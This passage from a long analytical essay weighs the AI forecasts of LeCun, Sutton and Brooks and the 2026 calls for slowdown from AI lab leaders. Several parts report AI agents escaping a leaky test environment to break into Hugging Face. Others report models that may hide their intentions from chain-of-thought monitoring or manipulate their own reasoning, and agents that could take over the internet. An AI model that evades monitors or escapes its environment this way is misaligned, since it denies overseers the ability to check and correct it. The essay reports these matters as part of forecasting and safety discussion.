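where s is the present state of the world, a is an action the system imagines taking, and s′ is the state it expects to follow. A system with a good f can plan. It imagines several sequences of actions, applies f again and again to follow each one forward, and carries out the sequence that should end closest to its goal. Someone working out how to get a sofa round a corner does much the same. LeCun asked in Seoul how a system without this ability could make sure that its actions are safe or will complete the task.

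Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless because much of the detail is random, like the movement of leaves on a tree. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts a summary of the scene instead. One network condenses the present scene into a list of numbers, another does the same for what comes next, and a third predicts the second list from the first. The summaries can omit the leaves and keep an approaching car. Engineers have to prevent the networks from giving every scene the same summary, because the predictions would then always be correct but useless.

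LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. That December, before the company launched, Smith (2025) reported that it was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion. It had raised over $1 billion by 1 April 2026, according to Brown University (2026), which also quotes LeCun calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He also wants the systems to have lasting memory, plan at several levels of detail and be safe by design. In a Paris lecture transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that developers instead add safety to language models afterwards, through further training.

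Researchers disagree about whether language models already contain a world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to match. So learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of whatever generated it. In a debate with LeCun covered by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown also pointed out that language models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

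Still, an Othello board, with its 64 squares and fixed rules, is much easier to model than a kitchen. A coding agent can also manage with a poor world model because it can run a program, see what happens and undo the damage, whereas a robot can't undo dropping a tray of glasses. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for physical work, where each failed attempt takes time or breaks something, than for software.

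### The compounding-error formula

LeCun's best-known argument is about how language models write. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token at a time and each new token depends on those before it. In posts from March 2023, collected in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he let e be the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

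P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

For e = 0.01, this is about 37% at n = 100 tokens and under 1% at 500. The chance drops to one half after roughly 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. In slides for a seminar at New York University, quoted by PPC Land, he called it "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

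The algebra is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions that may fail: that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

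*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small share of key tokens decides whether a long answer stays coherent, and that the other tokens are much less likely to contain errors. Suppose 10 tokens in a 100-token answer are key and have an error rate of 1%, while the other 90 have a rate of 0.01%. The chance of a correct answer is then 90%, compared with 37% if all 100 had a rate of 1%. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the answer, that chance still falls as answers get longer, only more slowly.

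Many slips are also harmless, because a model that picks an odd word or a clumsy method can still reach a correct answer. LeCun's own definition of e excludes such slips, so e can be much lower than the rate at which a model writes something strange.

The assumption that does most of the damage is that nothing repairs an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds it into a more formal version of the argument as a condition that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. But models trained to reason often notice that an approach is failing and start again. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability e at each step and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability r. In the long run, the share of the time that it is on track settles at

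r / (e + r)

With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is 91%, however long the answer is. Tools can raise r a great deal, because a model that runs its program or checks its proof with software such as Lean can find errors it would otherwise have missed. LeCun's formula still fairly describes a model that writes straight through with no way to check its work, which is roughly how people used chatbots in early 2023.

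For a while, AI agents seemed to behave much as the formula predicts. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Ord took this as a sign that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

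The rule also predicts that the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR found it was between a quarter and a sixth, so agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than they would if the risk of failure were constant. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task stayed constant, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the ones still running are mostly easy. GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length fit that explanation.

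Even if the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, it wouldn't cap what these models can do, because it keeps falling as models improve. If the public time horizon rose from one hour to 27 in 20 months, the failure rate per hour of human work fell by a factor of about 27. LeCun was right that training can't bring e to zero, but that would limit progress only if e stopped shrinking.

None of this answers a deeper worry raised in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), that training on the next token may never teach a model to plan properly. The paper separates this problem from errors that build up while a model writes. A model that hadn't learned to plan would have a bad plan from the start, so catching slips along the way wouldn't help much.

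### LeCun's replies to Hinton and Bengio

LeCun has publicly disagreed with Hinton and Bengio, his fellow prizewinners, since 2023. That June he and Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. In October he told Tegmark online that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were helping those who wanted to ban open AI research.

In 2026 LeCun has mostly attacked the heads of AI companies instead. On 1 October he told Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "completely deluded" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He also dismissed the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hinton and Bengio treat as a warning. He said the agents were doing what people had asked and escaped because their test environment was "leaky and horribly designed". Eleven days later in Seoul he called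 an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI isn't intelligent enough to control humanity. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system can appear suddenly, and thinks that with proper standards AI would be safer to develop than a jet aircraft.

A better test environment might well have stopped the agents. But that defence weakens as models get better at finding software flaws, which LeCun accepts they are good at. His reassurance about takeover also depends on his technical view. If he is wrong about where language models are heading, models that are "not intelligent enough" in 2026 could be intelligent enough by 2030. The criminal misuse that Bengio worries about doesn't require human-level AI.

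### Sutton: imitation without a goal

Sutton starts from a different question, how a system can learn what is right. He gave his answer on 26 September 2025 in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*).

Sutton argued that language models imitate people, learning what a person would say in a situation rather than what will happen next. Patel objected that predicting the next token and correcting the prediction is a way of learning what will happen next. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, while experience consists of what the world does in response.

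He also denied that the models have a goal. When Patel suggested next-token prediction as the goal, Sutton said it doesn't count because it "doesn't change the world". He argued that without a goal, no answer is better than another, so the model has no standard for correcting itself.

Reinforcement learning supplies that standard. Sutton's best-known contribution, temporal-difference learning, also deals with rewards that come very late, as in a chess game whose result arrives only at the end. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from each situation s, and updates it after every step:

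V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received on the way, and α sets the size of the correction. If a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece and then puts it at 80%, an α of 0.1 raises its estimate for the earlier position to 53%. The rise from 50% to 80% also reinforces the move that led to the capture, long before the game is over. Sutton told Patel that someone building a company over ten years learns in the same way from signs of progress.

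Sutton's third complaint was that language models don't learn on the job, because nothing that happens after release changes their connection strengths. New employees become useful by picking up the habits of their particular clients and colleagues, which no training could have covered in advance. His big world hypothesis is that the world is so much larger than any mind that no mind can ever finish learning.

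Patel answered that a model does adapt within a conversation, for instance when it drops a wrong approach to a mathematical problem and tries another. Claude did this repeatedly on Knuth's problem. Sutton's remark that models make no changes in response to events is therefore wrong about behaviour within a task. It does hold for a model's connection strengths, which contain most of what the model could carry over to its next task.

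They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought that children learn a great deal by copying adults, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's point that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Sutton accepted this but called copying a small addition to trial and error. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. If so, the autumn's mathematics is a poor guide to how close AI is, because mathematics is not part of what a squirrel can do. But Patel wanted to know what lets people reach the Moon, and copying may matter more for that than Sutton allows.

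### The Bitter Lesson and reinforcement learning

Many people who build language models cite Sutton in support of their approach. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing amounts of computation, such as search and learning, repeatedly beat methods built on human knowledge. Training ever larger networks on ever more text looks like a clear example of such a general method.

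In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that language models work because they use enormous computation, but that they take their knowledge from people, and the internet is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, much as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo. AlphaGo had started from human games, while AlphaZero learned Go only by playing against itself.

An obvious objection is that language models no longer learn only by imitation, since companies also reward them for solving problems, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet* calls the technique vital to training today's chatbots. Patel asked Sutton why a model that had learned from text couldn't then learn from experience. Sutton said that nothing prevents this in principle, but that in practice researchers had always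 become attached to human knowledge and lost to others who did without it.

That is a claim about researchers' habits, and so far the habit hasn't hurt them. Every leading model of 2026 starts from human text, and practice by trial and error has made such models much better. AlphaGo also beat the world's best players before AlphaZero existed, so even if Sutton's pattern repeats, the method that eventually loses could still achieve a great deal first. Sutton conceded to Patel that a model can have a real goal in mathematics, which is to find the proof. But he objects that the rules of mathematics are already known, whereas a system in the physical world must first learn what its actions do.

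By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, told Sequoia Capital that companies can train a model in advance as much as they like, but that it is a mistake to stop training it afterwards. In July the two men had left Keen Technologies, the company of the game developer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab in Toronto (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build an agent with a trillion connections that learns continuously on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses. Javed admits that current hardware cannot do this but thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. So a researcher can consider language models a dead end and still expect human-level AI quite soon.

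### What the models have done since

Some of what the two men said is specific enough to compare with events.

| Claim | When | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | January 2022 | Wrong; GPT-4 answered such questions easily in 2023 |
| LeCun: long answers go wrong unless models stop writing token by token | March 2023 | Wrong for systems that can check their work |
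| Sutton: models don't learn on the job | September 2025 | Still largely true |
| Sutton: generative AI can't make real discoveries | June 2026 | Wrong in mathematics |
| LeCun: no car drives itself everywhere, and no robot matches an eight-year-old | November 2026 | True |

LeCun made the first prediction on Fridman's podcast, saying that no text in the world describes something so obvious, but models learned it from text anyway. He could answer that describing a push is different from giving one, but that is a different and weaker claim than the one he made.

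The second failed more slowly. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours while still writing one token at a time. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Even if each line counts as a single step, a system that couldn't repair its mistakes would need an error rate below one in 24 million for an even chance of getting the proof right. No model is that reliable, but a checker rejects bad steps and the model tries again, so the errors don't accumulate.

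In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI only replays knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software, and he attributed the exception to the predictable sequences in those fields. But his formula suggests that compounding errors should have hurt models most in these fields, where they now do best, because one wrong step ruins a proof while a conversational answer can survive several. A better explanation is that work in these fields can be checked automatically. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis also wasn't predictable in any ordinary sense. A week earlier, forecasters still expected one around 2035, according to a post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

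Sutton's claim about discovery was already doubtful when he made it. He argued in June that generative AI is good at imitation but can't evaluate its own output (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). A month earlier, AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, followed in September, and hundreds of further solutions came in October (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*).

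People helped with the largest of these results. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge gives Claude more credit. He wrote that he brought the two of them to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he expected one step in Claude's argument to astonish other mathematicians. The proof shows that a system built on a language model can contribute new ideas, which a mere imitator could not, though it doesn't show that AI can choose and pursue a great problem without people. Sutton can still say that Lean did the evaluating, but then his point applies to a bare language model and not to the systems mathematicians use.

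### Physical skill and learning on the job

LeCun responded to the Riemann proof on 22 November, after Elon Musk had declared that superintelligence was here. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that cars still can't drive themselves under all conditions despite billions of hours of training data, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without any training.

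Readers replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The first reply supports LeCun's argument more than it weakens it, because he says machines lack those years of seeing and moving. The second is true, but those services don't meet the standard he set. The slow spread of working technology is a separate issue, which concerns Rodney Brooks more.

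The gap in physical skill is real, but it is weak evidence against language models in particular, because no other method, including LeCun's, has produced a robot with a child's general abilities. In July 2026, LeCun told the RAISE conference that language models are "completely useless" with real signals such as industrial sensor data (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026)). A fair test would assign the same unfamiliar household jobs, with equal practice, to a robot with a learned world model and a robot controlled by a language model.

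Learning on the job is closer to being tested. If engineers simply keep adjusting a network's connection strengths after release, new lessons overwrite old ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, for over 35 years. Sutton calls it "totally curable". He would give every connection its own learning speed, so that most barely change when the network learns something new. He would also keep adding new units with random connections so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. Javed doubts that anyone could apply this to an existing model, because a network has to acquire the learning speeds while it trains from scratch.

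Partial exceptions already exist. Javed grants that the coding tool Cursor updates its text-completion model from what its users do, but it pools data from thousands of people, so no user can teach a private copy something specific. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 (Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*). Sutton and Javed still described it as unsolved in their 2026 interview.

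## Rodney Brooks: dated predictions and the slowness of deployment

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, is less concerned with whether language models are the right method than with how long new machines take to change the world. He entered AI as a graduate student in 1976, ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1997, and co-founded several robot companies, including iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). On 1 January 2018 he complained on his blog that people who make wild predictions about AI take no responsibility for them. He then published several dozen dated predictions of his own and promised to score them every New Year until 2050, when he will be 95. Anyone can therefore look up what Brooks expected, whereas Hinton and Hofstadter mostly described their old expectations from memory.

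### How the predictions work

In Brooks's predictions, "NET 2028" means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means that it will happen by that year, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. Each January he colour-codes the dates that have passed as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had already developed. If nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, he put it a very long way off, even if physics allowed it. He considered a prototype still far from a product. If a technology was already in wide use and needed only gradual improvement, he thought the improved version might arrive fairly soon, unless people didn't want it. He warned that even this method can be too optimistic, citing IPv6, a 1996 standard that lets far more devices connect to the internet. It faced no technical obstacles, and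 his rules would have led him to expect universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, its share ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic.

The table shows how some of the predictions stood in late July 2026, when Brooks published *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct, in his view: language models, in 2023 |
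| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within an area of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo offers something close, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo plans to reach 10 in 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic, in his view |
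| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from van to house | NET 2025 | None |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |

Most of these are NET ("no earlier than") predictions, which fail only if something happens early and count as correct even if it never happens. Anyone who had written "NET 2040" beside every item would therefore have a very good score so far. Brooks more or less concedes this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now thinks were wildly optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong".

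The score can therefore test whether the people promoting a technology were too early, but it can't show that Brooks knows when things will happen. On self-driving cars, the promoters were too early. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 forecasts that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen had come due, and none had come true.

His BY dates are riskier, and his record on them is mixed. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that sell them have paused flights. He gave himself full marks for predicting the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. Language models fit the dates, but counting them is generous because they are deep neural networks themselves.

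### Taxis with helpers out of sight

By January 2025 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that Brooks admits looks and feels like the one he had ruled out before 2032. He put it under "hemming and hawing", a category he added that month for achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but fall short of what companies had promised. In 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human help, but Waymo's cars can call on remote workers, who look at the camera images and tell them what to do. Gig workers also earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

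A power cut that put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how important the helpers were. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a stop sign but sometimes requests confirmation from a person. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up, and cars waiting for a reply blocked junctions.

Brooks has a point, because the savings from removing the driver shrink if each car needs a lot of help, and the companies don't publish how often they intervene. But a remote worker who answers an occasional question isn't driving. For a passenger, or a taxi driver worried about work, the service arrived about eight years before the date Brooks predicted. The extra category also makes his predictions harder to prove wrong, since he can decide afterwards that an event doesn't quite count.

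He was stricter with himself about the prediction for 50 cities, since he now counts taxis that have remote helpers. Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and plans to double that in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50 and prove him wrong. In May 2026 it took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. But it is growing fast in San Francisco. Public figures suggested it had about 800 cars there in August 2025. A year later, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks put the number it had a licence to operate there at about 4,000. He calls this tiny compared with all the cars in the city. It is, but a few more years of such growth would change that.

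### What the scorecard leaves out

Brooks answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming, because he expected something big but had no idea what. In January 2023 he wrote that language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023). When he first tried ChatGPT on a programming job, it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. By January 2026 he acknowledged real progress in coding assistants, but still called coding a narrow use.

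Brooks (2017) argued that machines were nowhere near doing AI research, since no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was a reasonable description in 2017. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, mostly on software tasks. Brooks had never predicted a date for this ability, so his scorecard doesn't list the fastest change in his field as a miss.

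Brooks may have marked himself too harshly on a related prediction. He says the conversational agent he predicted has not arrived because language models remember only the text of the current conversation and need another kind of memory. By 2025 ChatGPT could already draw on earlier conversations, though this is far from the continuous understanding of a person's life that he has in mind.

### One performance, and five iPods

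Brooks has argued since at least 2015, when he wrote *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, that people misjudge AI by treating it like a person. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer those questions, although people who saw the caption assumed the systems could.

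Current chatbots answer all his Frisbee questions easily, so the example is out of date. People can still make the mistake he described, because AI's abilities are uneven. They can also make the opposite mistake and infer from one silly answer that a system understands nothing, as Hofstadter did with GPT-3.

He illustrates a second error with the iPod. Between 2003 and 2007, the memory of a model costing about $400 doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate, the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone that year held 256, because people could already carry all their music and had stopped asking for more. Exponential growth can also end at a physical limit, and some growth only looks exponential. Brooks put AI in the last group. He wrote that deep learning was an isolated success that took 30 years to achieve, and that no law determines how often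 such successes come.

METR's time horizon is better evidence of sustained growth than the iPod example. It has doubled nearly 16 times since 2019, compared with four doublings for the iPod. If the change of tasks in 2026 distorted the last figure by a factor of two, that would account for only one doubling. Demand also seems less likely to run out, since a company that can hand a day's work to an AI system would probably like to hand over a week's. Chips, electricity or money could still limit growth. Brooks is right that a past trend doesn't guarantee future growth, but AI's gains since 2017 don't look like an isolated event.

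### Why a robot needs touch

Investors are putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots, which are supposed to take over manual work without changes to the workplace. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the remaining gap "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Six months later, Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, as Scientific American reported. Fortune (2025) quoted him calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, so he has an interest in the matter. He also has unusual experience, having sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories.

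Brooks's argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* is mainly about data. The robot makers Figure and Tesla had said they would train their humanoids on videos of people using their hands. They hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, in which networks learned from huge numbers of examples. Brooks replies that in all three fields engineers had first worked out how to prepare the data. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods engineers had developed to send voices down telephone lines. Image systems borrow a structure from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, which lets them recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Language models start from writing, which people invented to carry language across time and distance. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch,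 store it and play it back.

A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some of these detect an object slipping or the skin stretching, and separate sensors in the muscles and tendons register force. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

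The film supports Brooks less firmly than he suggests. Losing feeling in part of her hand made the woman slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match. When a reader asked whether a robot that works around the clock needs to be as fast as a person, Brooks answered that he wasn't arguing about speed, yet the film mostly shows her slowing down. In Brooks's favor, the woman could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, while a robot that has learned only from video has no experience of using such signals.

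Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their systems learn a rule that turns the current sensor readings directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He also suggests, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

Another reader pointed out that sceptics had also thought machines could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things that a machine has never seen or felt. Language models did, and Brooks admits that it made his head spin. But the two cases differ, because a language model learns from text and has to produce text, while a robot has to produce forces, which video doesn't record. Researchers are working on this gap, including an MIT group that has people work with a glove carrying a robot hand with touch sensors, so that the system records contact as well as movement.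 Brooks's argument is therefore strong against training on video alone, but weaker as a forecast for all humanoids until 2036.

Safety is a separate obstacle. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks calculates that its motors must use eight times as much energy to keep it upright. If it topples, its weight also falls from twice the height, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A commenter apparently speaking for the manufacturer Agility Robotics replied that a robot safe enough to work beside people in industry was about 24 months off, so that disagreement should be settled by late 2027.

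### The time between an ability and its effects

Brooks's most general claim is that four processes run at very different speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can spread within a year. Wide deployment takes 20 years or more even for software, and reshaping an economy takes more than 50. People go wrong when they see one process moving quickly and expect the others to keep up. For example, a van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a German motorway in 1987, but driverless taxis still serve only a few cities.

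His objection is easiest to see as a sum:

date of effect = date of capability + time to deploy

Suppose AI learns to do a certain job in 2030 instead of 2040, and deployment takes 20 years either way. The effects then arrive in 2050 instead of 2060. Someone who expects the job to disappear in 2031 is wrong by 19 years, even if they are right about what AI can do. Hinton's radiology forecast failed partly for this reason. Brooks's point about deployment concerns only this delay, so it is no reason to think that capabilities are growing slowly.

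Brooks has good grounds for expecting slow deployment where machines do physical work. Chips became cheap because a smaller switch can still represent a yes or a no, whereas a smaller robot may not be able to lift what it needs to. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Brooks's guess that shrinking such machines might cut their price by a factor of four at most. Yet Brooks was surprised by how fast some hardware had spread. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those flights, so it didn't have to wait for other organisations to change their habits.

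His case is weaker for software. He cites the operating system Linux, which dates from 1991 but which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. But Linux competed with established products that did the same job, including Microsoft's own. When a reader suggested that such cycles are getting shorter, Brooks accused him of wanting to live in a special time. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes the opposite accusation, that the slow view is popular because people want it to be true. Neither accusation is evidence of how quickly companies are adopting AI.

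In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that deployment will take a long time, even though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. This view is compatible with Hinton's about the pace of AI itself. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise AI executives who ignore such bottlenecks and people who treat them as the end of the discussion. They would rather ask how to make drug testing faster without making it less safe, so they treat deployment time as something people can shorten. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment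 Institute in April 2025.

### Where little has to change first

Software agents weaken the comparison with taxis and robots because they run on computers that companies already own and use the same programs and websites as the staff. Humanoid makers promise robots that fit into existing workplaces, and software agents already do so for office work. A company still has to check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Even at OpenAI, which has strong reason to adopt its own agents, its agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks of a few hours in October 2026, although their success rate had doubled since March.

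AI research is a special case, since AI could speed it up even if only a few companies adopted the tools. METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were growing about twice as fast as before suggests this may be happening. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They are questioning the capability itself, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

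Harm can also come before wide adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test environment, and hackers were already misusing Anthropic's coding tool in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying on alignment alone. But resilience depends on organisations repairing their software and changing how they work, which they themselves say is slow. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to fix the security flaws it finds.

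## Autumn 2026: forecasts of a few years or less from inside the field

The idea that AI could do great harm before most organisations have adopted it became far more urgent in autumn 2026, when several people in or close to the leading AI companies warned of catastrophe within a few years or even months. By mid-November their estimates had reached the leaders of the European Union. The main speakers are younger than those in the earlier cases. Jakub Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017 and has been its chief scientist since 2024, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist*. Paul Christiano, who gave the most alarming estimates, finished his doctorate in 2017, according to Filan's (2021) interview with him. Neither has expectations from decades ago to compare with the present, but both know the newest systems much better than Hofstadter or Knuth does.

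Pachocki, Christiano and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason for concern.

### Calls for caution from OpenAI and Anthropic

In *An Alien Mind*, published on OpenAI's website on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) drew on internal results to write that progress could well continue at its current speed until AI drives its own development. He expected the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution". He recalled that early results on training models to reason had convinced him in mid-2023 that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. He gave no date for superintelligence and no probability of disaster.

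Pachocki was also worried because OpenAI is getting worse at checking its models. Its main method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while solving a problem. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish anything in that text, so training gives the model no direct reason to hide its intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. There is a case for slowing down if models become more capable while the checks get weaker, even without a date for superintelligence. Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become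 common and called for international coordination.

OpenAI published another post the same day about how much its researchers gain from AI. They were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The company had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Pachocki says OpenAI works towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and because the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. Every competitor can give the same reasons for not slowing down first.

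Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026)). He worried that in six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Taking over the internet is a narrower event than taking over the world, and he gave no probability that agents would do it. He told CBS that the "exponential" development of AI was a "warning sign" (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026)).

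Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) sets out the three parts of his plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this on its own, with desks, badges and laptops. The US government would let AI companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies don't speed up while American ones hold back. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. According to WAM's *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI development over risks to humans* (2026), he did not want to halt training or technological progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed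 with him in public.

### The October letter

On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter asking for an international body on containment, the measures that keep an AI system inside the environment its makers have chosen. Constantin reports that the body would keep a record of failures and set containment standards for AI models that can hack. In a separate letter, Bengio urged researchers to leave the leading companies.

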